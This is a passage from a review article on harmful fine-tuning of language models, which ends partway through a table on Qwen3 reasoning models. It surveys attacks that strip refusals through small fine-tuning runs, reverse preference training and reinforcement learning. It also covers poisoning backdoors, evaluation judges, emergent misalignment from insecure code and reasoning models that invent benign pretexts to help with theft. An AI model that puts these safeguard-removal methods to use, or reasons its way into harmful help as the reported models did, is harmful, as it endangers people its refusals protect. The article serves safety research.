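# Harmful fine-tuning of language models: attacks and defenses

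## What harmful fine-tuning is and who can do it

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens or removes a language model's refusals of dangerous requests. Companies and hobbyists commonly fine-tune models that someone else built, training them on a small, chosen set of examples to make them better at a particular job. Some people do this to remove the refusals, but the refusals can also weaken when someone only wants a better customer-service bot. Researchers began publishing on the problem in late 2023 and have since demonstrated many attacks, looked inside models for the cause, and proposed dozens of defenses, many of which later attackers have beaten.

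### How a chat model is made

Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, pretraining now uses tens of trillions of tokens for models with upwards of a trillion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine what a model outputs. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, models learn most of their core knowledge at this stage, and developers find it hard to remove knowledge afterwards.

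Next, in safety training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and often on comparisons between better and worse answers. This changes how the model responds to a request for, say, a nerve agent recipe, but it mostly leaves in place what the model has learned about chemistry.

Fine-tuning by a customer or a downloader is an optional last stage of training. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why providers usually do not repeat safety training after a customer's run. Repeating it for every customer costs too much, and it can damage the skill the customer paid for.

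Three terms describe what happens during training. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's predictions match the training examples. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The learning rate sets how big a step the training program takes in the direction that lowers the loss. For a prompt $x$ with a desired answer $y$, the usual loss is

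$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token $y_t$ of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In its simplest form, one training step replaces the weights $\Phi$ with $\Phi - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L$ the gradient.

That formula has no term for safety. The training steps make whatever responses are in the examples more likely, whether those are refusals or willing answers to harmful requests. When the examples are unrelated to safety, such as tax questions, nothing in the formula penalizes the model for losing refusals unless someone adds a penalty.

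Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and for a large model that takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offered a much cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Take one of the model's weight matrices, $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices instead, $B$ (size $d \times r$) and $A$ (size $r \times k$), where the rank $r$ is a small number. The adapted model then uses

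$$W = W_0 + BA$$

in place of $W_0$. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins. The savings are large. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of the language model GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-2 adapter for it holds about 49,000. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues shrank the file that stores a customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

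LoRA is cheaper than full fine-tuning but teaches a model less when the dataset is very large. Thinking Machines found that it matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. The harmful datasets in this literature are mostly small, so an attacker loses little performance by using LoRA.

### Hosted services and open weights

Who can harmfully fine-tune a model depends on who holds its weights. In hosted fine-tuning, customers upload data, and the provider trains the model, keeps it and runs it. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organizations used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and change them.

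| | Hosted fine-tuning | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The customer chooses it; the provider can inspect, edit or reject it | The downloader chooses it, and nobody else need see it |
| Training method | The provider decides, though some services offer choices | The downloader decides |
| Length of training | The provider sets or limits it | The downloader decides, within a budget |
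| Later use | The provider runs the model and can filter, monitor or withdraw it | The downloader runs it, and nobody can recall the copies |

The left-hand column is a simplification, because some hosted customers control more than the data. Huang and colleagues assume that customers control only the data, and most defenses for hosted services rely on that assumption. But the *lora primer* in the documentation for Thinking Machines' hosted training service advises customers on choosing a learning rate, which it says is usually the most important setting in an experiment. A defense that works only at the provider's preferred learning rate would be a poor fit for such a service.

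Some attacks involve no training by the victim. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can access: the training data, the weights, a hosted interface, or the public sites where people share adapters. On those sites, an attacker can post a tampered LoRA adapter and wait for others to merge it into their own models.

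The settings differ most in the last row of the table. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Content filters released with open weights do not help much either, because users can switch them off.

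This is why a defense can work well in a hosted service and be useless for open weights. The field sorts defenses by when they act:

- An alignment-stage defense changes safety training so that later harmful fine-tuning fails.
- A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the customer's training run so that it protects refusals while the model learns the task.
- Post-fine-tuning repair alters the weights afterwards to restore refusals.
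- Data screening checks the uploaded examples before training starts.

Everything on that list except the alignment-stage defense needs a provider standing between the user and the model. A downloader who wants an unrestricted model will not add a protective term to the loss, will not run a repair step, and uploads nothing for anyone to screen. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a test suite for open-weight models, therefore concentrate on alignment-stage defenses, since these are part of the weights that the developer releases. (Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data has the same advantage.)

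Alignment-stage defenses are much harder to make work in the open setting, though. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) examines a halfway arrangement in which the developer locks a small safety-critical part of the weights and leaves the rest open. The attacker still chooses the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the whole training pipeline for the open part. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can at best make this onerous. *Gradient Immunity* suggests a limit to how onerous it needs to be, because an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model instead, and protecting the released one then matters less.

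### Kinds of attack

Researchers classify attacks by intent, by data and by training method.

Harmful fine-tuning can be deliberate or accidental. Huang and colleagues stress a slightly odd deliberate case, in which a customer corrupts a hosted model to get the provider into legal trouble for its answers. A simpler motive is to get harmful answers, or a model that never refuses. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. In the accidental case, a customer fine-tunes on unchecked data that includes some harmful examples, or on clean data that still weakens the model's refusals. Huang and colleagues judge accidents to be more common than attacks, which is plausible, but they don't give a count.

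Fine-tuning data can be openly harmful, disguised or benign. Openly harmful data consists of dangerous requests with willing answers. Disguised data carries harmful content in a form that screening does not recognize, and benign data contains no harmful examples. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe the openly harmful and benign cases with a single parameter $p$, the fraction of the dataset that is harmful, so benign fine-tuning is the case $p = 0$. By their account, disguise became a research topic after OpenAI, Google and other large providers responded to the first attacks by filtering uploads. Filtering made openly harmful data less effective, so attackers turned to data that would pass. Benign data passes easily, but they find that it does less damage than harmful data does when there is no filter.

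Attackers only need to disguise harmful training data when someone else might inspect it. When Hossain and colleagues ran attacks designed for hosted services on open-weight models, they dropped the concealment and trained on entirely harmful data. Data is also a poor guide to intent, since a determined attacker may upload only harmless examples and a careless customer may upload very harmful ones.

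The training method is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers using the loss given above. Preference training instead uses two answers to the same request and makes one more likely relative to the other; an attacker reverses the labels so that training favors the harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning attacks came later; the survey by Huang and colleagues lists one from October 2025 that uses GRPO, a method that grades several answers to each prompt against one another.

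Reinforcement learning does not need written harmful answers, so a provider that screens uploads would have only the prompts and the scoring rule to examine. Most published defenses assume that the attacker trains the model to imitate example answers, and Huang and colleagues list preference training among the gaps. Using LoRA does not prevent reinforcement learning from working either. Thinking Machines found that, at least on mathematics problems, LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1.

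The definition excludes some related subjects. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around refusals without changing any weights. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input, whereas most harmful fine-tuning produces what Li and colleagues call safety alignment drift, a general shift that needs no trigger. Someone who holds the weights can also remove refusals by editing the model directly, without training, so an open-weight defense that blocks only fine-tuning would not stop them.

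### How researchers measure the damage

The basic procedure is to give the model a list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and judge its answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A harmfulness score rates how useful the answers are. Papers use these names inconsistently. Huang and colleagues, for example, use "harmful score" both for the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags and for a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4, depending on which paper they are describing.

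The commonest harmfulness score is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built because earlier measures gave credit for any answer that was not a refusal. A language model acting as judge decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not) and grades how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that the program then converts to run from 0 to 1. The score is

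$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

An answer that complies, with 0.75 for specificity and 0.5 for persuasiveness, scores 0.625, the mean of the two. An answer that complies but contains nothing useful scores 0, the same as a refusal. An average score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the attack success rate is 50%. If every answer scored exactly 0.5, counting non-refusals would give an attack success rate of 100%, while counting scores above 0.5 would give 0%.

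Researchers also need to know whether an attack preserves the model's capability, meaning its performance on ordinary tasks. Attackers want to preserve it because a model that agrees to everything but can do nothing is of little use to them. Hossain and colleagues count only attacks that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10% of its original value. When they lifted that limit, some models scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT but may have been too damaged to give practical help.

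In hosted fine-tuning, the equivalent check is accuracy on the customer's own task, because a defense has to let the customer's training succeed as well as keep harmfulness low. But accuracy doesn't reveal whether a model has become harmful. Huang and colleagues show results for Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, trained to classify sentence sentiment with a growing share of harmful examples mixed in. Harmfulness climbed while classification accuracy barely moved, so a customer who tested only the classifier would not have noticed the change.

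Researchers often use four collections of requests. BeaverTails pairs harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers, so it is used to train refusals, simulate attacks and test models. The examples for each purpose must be different, or the test means little. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests and comes with its own classifier. AdvBench has 520 requests written by a language model, and it is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests in it for bomb-making instructions. Their own set, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories, and the leading models of the time refused every request.

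The judge is the weakest part of the procedure. Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, most of them to jailbreak prompts. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT judge were each off by about 0.01 on average, which suggests that a good judge nearly eliminates this error.

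*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, with 6,642 human labels on the output of jailbreak attacks and finds accuracy close to chance. One reason is that some attacks make thousands of attempts and count a single flagged answer as success, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. But the human labelers saw only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, and none of the models had undergone harmful fine-tuning. The result is therefore a warning about hard cases, not an error rate for research on harmful fine-tuning. Judge mistakes could still inflate results in this field, on a smaller scale, when researchers try many training runs and report the most harmful, as Hossain and colleagues do with 40 runs for each attack and model.

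*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, reports a typical mistake. In 500 answers that people also checked, the judge flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones as harmful, or about 14%, and missed 3 harmful ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate. At that error rate, a model that never complied would still show an attack success rate of about 14%. Small differences between defenses may therefore come from judge error, but a rise from almost nothing to 90% is too large for this kind of error to explain.

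### Chronology

Three groups published the first demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning on October 4 and 5, 2023, according to the dates Huang and colleagues give, soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning. A few methods that now count as defenses are about as old, but the first cluster of defenses appeared in early 2024, starting in February with Vaccine, which is applied during alignment. From late 2024, other researchers retested published defenses with stronger attacks and broke several of them. Such retests were still appearing in May 2026, when *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) came out. That same month, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

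## Experiments on how little training removes refusals

Most of the evidence about harmful fine-tuning comes from comparing a model's answers before and after training on a small dataset. The fine-tuning is the only difference between the two versions, so it must have caused any large change in refusals.

The first of these experiments date from October 2023 and used models that are now old. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and Llama 2 7B Chat, the smallest in a family of open-weight models from Meta. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight open-weight models from five organizations. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion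 parameters.

| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 | Answers with the top harm rating | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 | Not given | Answers with the top harm rating | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 | Not given | Answers with the top harm rating | 0.3% | 80.0% |
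| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 100 | 1 GPU-hour | Requests answered | 0% | 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | Not published | Under $200 | Requests refused | 95% | 0.6% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s, which is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal.

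Yang and colleagues tested the models on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which their training examples covered, and all eight models answered at least 98% of the questions. The training examples were all in English, yet the trained Llama model also answered 98.5% of the test questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each. These results rule out the possibility that the models had only memorized a few bad answers. The Llama model's average on six tests of ordinary ability fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. Meta had used about 100,000 examples for safety training, a thousand times as many as the attack needed.

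Lermen and colleagues showed that a model's size did not protect it, at least in this family. Their $200 budget covered writing the training data with another model and renting a single GPU. They did not release the dataset, so outsiders don't know how many examples it took. The trained model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, went from 0.62 to 0.63. The price then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for under $0.50 and from the 70-billion-parameter version for under $2.50.

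Qi and colleagues tried three kinds of data, the first of which was openly harmful. For the second, they wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to put obedience first. The rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0% to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2 7B. The test prompts included the same obedience wording, but that wording alone had not broken the original models. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the examples. Other researchers soon used fine-tuning to remove refusals from GPT-4 as well.

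### Harmless training data

The third kind of data was ordinary instruction data from Alpaca and Dolly, and Qi and colleagues trained on each for a single pass. Both are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, which developers commonly use to make models better at following instructions.

| Model | Dataset | Top-rated harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
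| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The damage was unintended and much smaller than from harmful examples. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and on every dataset. Training more aggressively than Meta's guidelines recommend increased the damage.

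In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless examples that most weaken refusals. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their similarity to a handful of harmful ones, measured using the model's internal activity or its gradients, and then trained Llama 2 7B Chat on the top 100. Like Qi and colleagues, they counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the top harm rating. The selected Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 71%, against 13% for 100 random ones. A hundred openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the harmless selection did at least as much damage. In Dolly, the best selection reached 53.3%, against 8.2% for random examples.

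The selected examples were mostly lists and mathematics, so He and colleagues checked whether the format itself mattered. Training on 100 randomly chosen list questions gave a rate of 39.4%, and training on 100 mathematics questions gave 56.3%. Rewriting the answers in 100 random examples as lists, without changing their content, raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the form of an answer can weaken refusals by itself. One guess is that training on these formats teaches the model to open with something other than an apology.

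Some of this damage looks avoidable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on the 100 examples ranked riskiest gave an attack success rate of 53.4%, while training on the 100 ranked safest gave 19.4%. Accuracy on new problems rose from 18.4% before training to 21.0% with the riskiest examples and 19.2% with the safest. A customer who picked the safest examples would have given up little accuracy, though the gain was small either way.

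In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters mostly kept refusing after fine-tuning. When they were trained on a cleaned version of Alpaca, their average harmfulness on AdvBench stayed between 1.00 and 1.13, on a scale where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. The top-100 selection from He and colleagues raised the average to at most 1.59, and obedience data of the kind Qi and colleagues used had even less effect.

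A different kind of harmless data did work: harmless requests that the model initially tends to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Training on these raised the AdvBench score to between 2.08 and 2.82, and a content filter flagged none of the examples. Openly harmful data raised it much further, to between 4.59 and 4.74. *Safety Offset Learning* proposes that the model learns to stop refusing harmless requests and generalizes this to harmful ones.

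A matched test supports this. The researchers made four versions of the same 100 examples. The answers were identical, but the model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Each version had only one training run, so the overall trend is more reliable than the difference between any two consecutive scores. A separate experiment showed a limit to the effect. When a superficial feature indicated which training requests to answer, the model seemed to learn that feature instead, and its behavior on harmful requests hardly changed.

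Fine-tuning on ordinary data can still make models less safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, also used Alpaca and Dolly, on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B, and safety declined in all six combinations. The results probably differ because of the amount of training. *Safety Offset Learning* compared models after 300 steps, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues made ten passes over 5,000 examples. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, an automatic safety score fell from about 5 to 4 early in training, then dropped sharply to below 1, so a customer who checked only early on could have missed most of the decline.

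The same study scored every example for risk and trained separate models on 1,000-example subsets. Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 71% after training on the riskiest subset of Dolly and 2.6% after training on the safest. The study also tested two versions of the ranking from He and colleagues on three models and two datasets. Harm fell steadily from the subset ranked riskiest to the one ranked safest in only one of the twelve trials. Harmless data therefore varies in how much damage it does, but a rule of thumb such as "avoid lists and mathematics", learned mostly on Llama 2, may not carry over to other models.

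### The share of harmful data

Real fine-tuning datasets often mix harmful and harmless examples, so it matters how harm grows with the harmful share. Huang and colleagues measured this on Llama 2 7B, in the sentiment experiment where harmfulness rose while accuracy on the customer's task barely changed. They took a version without safety training, safety-trained it on 1,000 examples, and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, varying the share that were harmful. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy without safety training.

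Harmfulness rose with the share in both copies. Safety training made the first copy only slightly more resistant, and that resistance disappeared once the share was high enough. The direction of the result is more useful than the exact numbers. A provider can't use them to decide what share is tolerable, because the safety training used only 1,000 examples, far fewer than Meta's 100,000.

Training on sentiment data alone hardly affected harmfulness, whereas training on Alpaca or Dolly increased it in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. Perhaps sentiment data had little effect because labelling a sentence positive or negative is so unlike answering a request.

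The effect of harmful examples depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on their share of it. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of answers with the highest harmfulness rating fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

The absolute number of damaging examples also seems to matter. In a fixed set of 1,000 examples, *Safety Offset Learning* raised the share of harmless requests that models tend to refuse from 10% to 100%. The attack success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.94, mostly after the share passed 70%. When the paper instead kept all 1,000 of these requests and added as many as 2,000 unrelated examples, their share fell to as little as a third, but the success rate stayed at 0.79 or higher in all but one mixture. A provider that looked only at percentages would have underestimated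 the risk from these larger datasets.

### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

In every experiment so far, the damage showed up as answers to harmful requests. But in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly on general questions unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that work, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model.

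In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the general bad behavior, so coding practice by itself is not the cause. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not produce it either, even though *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way still write insecure code about as often as those trained without the educational request. This suggests that the apparent purpose of the code matters as well as its flaws.

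*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports rates from a later version of the experiment. After training on insecure code, 35.8% of answers to the general test questions were misaligned. With the educational framing, the rate was 0.6%, but it rose to 7.3% when the test prompt included the educational context. These misaligned answers clustered on two questions, about gender roles and about ruling the world. When the model being trained, rather than another company's model, had written the educational examples, the rate in that context was 0.05%.

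*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found worse behavior on all six of its tests, with misalignment up 13.4 percentage points on the main one and deception up 23.1. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became misaligned consistently across repeated runs, mostly at the largest sizes. In the same attempt, stopping training early removed the effect in one model but only hid it in another. Training on insecure code can therefore cause broad misbehavior, but much less reliably than training on harmful answers removes refusals.

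### Reinforcement learning

All the attacks described so far train a model to imitate example answers. If removing refusals depended on imitation, a provider could focus on checking the answers that customers upload. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, so it can be used to test whether imitation is necessary.

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with 64 harmful prompts and a scorer that rewarded harmful responses. Across five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate averaged 96.01%, counting only answers with the top harm rating. Imitation training on the same prompts averaged about 85%. Ten prompts were enough to reach 89.1% on Llama 3 8B.

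The answers differed in kind as well. Models trained by imitation often kept a disclaimer or dodged part of the question, while the models trained by reinforcement learning answered directly. Capability mostly survived. On classification and mathematics tests, four of the five models did at least as well after the attack as before it, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 81.0% to 75.3%. (One of the five, a DeepSeek reasoning model, had received no dedicated safety training and already gave top-rated harmful answers to between a quarter and a third of requests, so its later score is less impressive than the others.)

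One language model graded the answers during training and another graded them in the final test, so the attacked models might partly have learned to write what such graders mark as harmful. Liu and colleagues report that the final grades agreed strongly with human ratings, so this probably explains little of the result.

Microsoft (2026) described a similar attack, GRP-Obliteration, and pointed out that developers normally use GRPO to make models safer. The attack uses one or more harmful prompts, again without example answers, so its effect clearly does not depend on imitation. SC Media's *Single prompt can undermine AI safety, Microsoft researchers find* reports that training on a single prompt was enough to undo safety training in 15 language models.

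### Limits of the experiments

Most of the models in these experiments have between 3 and 13 billion parameters. Researchers choose them because training them many times takes relatively little compute, but they are far smaller than the models most people now use. The main exceptions are the commercial models and the Llama models with 70 billion parameters. These larger Llama models lost their refusals as readily as the small models did.

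Measured attack success rates depend on the scoring method and vary between runs. For the selected Alpaca examples, He and colleagues got a rate of 94.6% by searching for refusal phrases and 71.0% by asking GPT-3.5 to rate the answers. When they trained on 100 random mathematics problems, the average rate was 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points over five runs. Many of the other results come from one run. These problems don't cast doubt on a change from 2% to 89%, but they make rankings of moderately damaging datasets unreliable.

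An answer can comply and still be useless to a criminal. In *Safety Offset Learning*, the dataset with an attack success rate of 0.94 had an average harmfulness of only 2.47 out of 5, so many answers avoided refusing without giving much help. The capability tests show that the model still knows what it knew before, but an exam such as MMLU doesn't measure whether its instructions for a crime would work. Human raters judged 76% of the answers from the Llama model that Yang and colleagues attacked to be extremely harmful, but nobody tried to carry out what the answers described.

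Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, came closer to measuring usefulness, with a 60-prompt test that included authorized computer-security tasks. They removed refusals by editing the model's internal activity instead of training it. Compliance with unsafe requests outside the authorized tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing refusals therefore revealed little extra skill in that model, though it might reveal more in a stronger one.

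## Experiments across model sizes, reasoning models, images and agents

Most of the experiments so far used small models, and a larger one could be safer or more vulnerable. It may have had more thorough safety training, but it also tends to learn more from each example, including harmful ones.

### Larger and newer models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested data poisoning on 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series (three generations of Llama, two each of Gemma and Qwen, and Yi 1.5), so large and small models from the same developer could be compared. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 100 (0% to 2%) were harmful requests with willing answers. The rest were passages from books.

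After five passes over the data, the researchers measured how far each model's StrongREJECT score had risen and fitted a regression of the form

$$\Delta S = \beta \log N + a_{\text{series}} + c_{\text{share}}$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the rise in the score, $N$ is the number of parameters, and the last two terms account for differences between model series and between harmful shares. The estimate for $\beta$ was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, the score of a model ten times larger would rise by about 0.15 more on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, a modest advantage for the attacker.

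The same trend appeared when the harmful examples were politically slanted commentary ($\beta$ = 0.040). The estimate was also positive for a backdoor that made models write insecure code (0.024), but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Gemma 2 was an exception, because its larger versions learned harmful behavior to a lesser extent than its smallest. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having singled out this series after seeing the results and still estimated a probability of about 96% that the reversal was real. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, could be the cause. Alternatively, the larger versions may be typical and the 2-billion-parameter version unusually weak, since it was more vulnerable than other models of its size.

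StrongREJECT also scores the quality of an answer, so some of the measured trend may come from the greater skill of larger models and not from a faster loss of refusals. Bowen and colleagues wanted a measure that included both compliance and skill, because misuse requires both, but $\beta$ therefore can't separate them. They also used only LoRA, so the trend might differ under full fine-tuning.

The newer models in *Safety Offset Learning* mostly kept refusing after training on ordinary instructions, but training on openly harmful examples can still remove refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three 2024 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples each. The attack success rate on requests for harmful code reached 97% to 98% in all three.

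None of these experiments changed the weights of a current frontier model. Extending the trend from 72 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems would be guesswork, because their safety training may differ as much as their size does. Outsiders can usually prompt the newest commercial models but often can't fine-tune them. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), for example, evaluates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 as released. Such tests measure how well a model refuses harmful requests now, but they don't measure how much training it would take to make the model stop refusing.

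### Why a constant number differs from a constant share

Bowen and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, but developers usually train larger models on more data. If an attacker had to supply a fixed percentage of that data, attacks would get harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption. (Souly also led the work on StrongREJECT.)

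Researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added documents to the training text that taught the models a backdoor, which made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 of these documents but failed with 100.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of the training text for every model, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents. Because the required number is constant instead, the attacker's work does not increase as the amount of clean data grows.

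Souly and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only if a trigger was present, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. For a harmless backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to succeed more than 80% of the time at every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000.

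The fine-tuning runs, though, varied the amount of data and not the size of the model, so the claim about growing models rests on the pretraining runs, mostly those with the gibberish backdoor. The backdoored Llama model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and its training set included one such refusal for every poisoned example. The order of the data also mattered, since enough clean training removed the backdoor almost completely when all the poisoned examples came first.

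The two studies are fairly consistent. For each share of harmful data, Bowen and colleagues trained every model on the same number of harmful examples, and the larger models generally learned more from them. Neither study gives reason to expect that size alone will protect a model.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before giving a final answer. Developers make one by training an existing model on worked solutions, or by using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If the existing model already refuses harmful requests, this training amounts to extensive benign fine-tuning.

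In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three reasoning models with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they were derived from. They then gave each reasoning model further safety training on 1,000 examples, either short refusals or refusals with long reasoning. The table shows what percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts a moderation model flagged, followed by accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

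| Stage | s1.1: harmful / GPQA | DeepSeek distilled: harmful / GPQA | LIMO: harmful / GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 / 40.4 | 16.7 / 40.4 | 16.7 / 40.4 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 / 58.6 | 50.7 / 55.6 | 29.5 / 49.5 |
| Then trained on short refusals | 0.8 / 35.4 | 6.3 / 40.4 | 1.2 / 34.9 |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 30.8 / 51.5 | 42.1 / 54.6 | 30.5 / 41.4 |

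Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found an even larger change across models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT prompts rose from below 5% before reasoning training on mathematics or code to between 60% and 95% afterwards. They counted even answers of fairly low harmfulness as successes, which may partly explain why their figures are higher than those from Huang and colleagues.

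Yong and Bach named their paper after what they saw in the models' reasoning. Asked how to steal customers' card details, a model would assume that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defenses, though nothing in the prompt suggested this, and then help. Reasoning like this preceded roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The models could still recognize harmful requests, and when asked to classify the same prompts as safe or unsafe, they were right 95% to 99% of the time.

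One might suspect that the act of reasoning does the harm, whatever the training. The Qwen3 models allow a fairly clean test, because users can switch their reasoning on and off without changing the weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, did this at four sizes:

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe final answers, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
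|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
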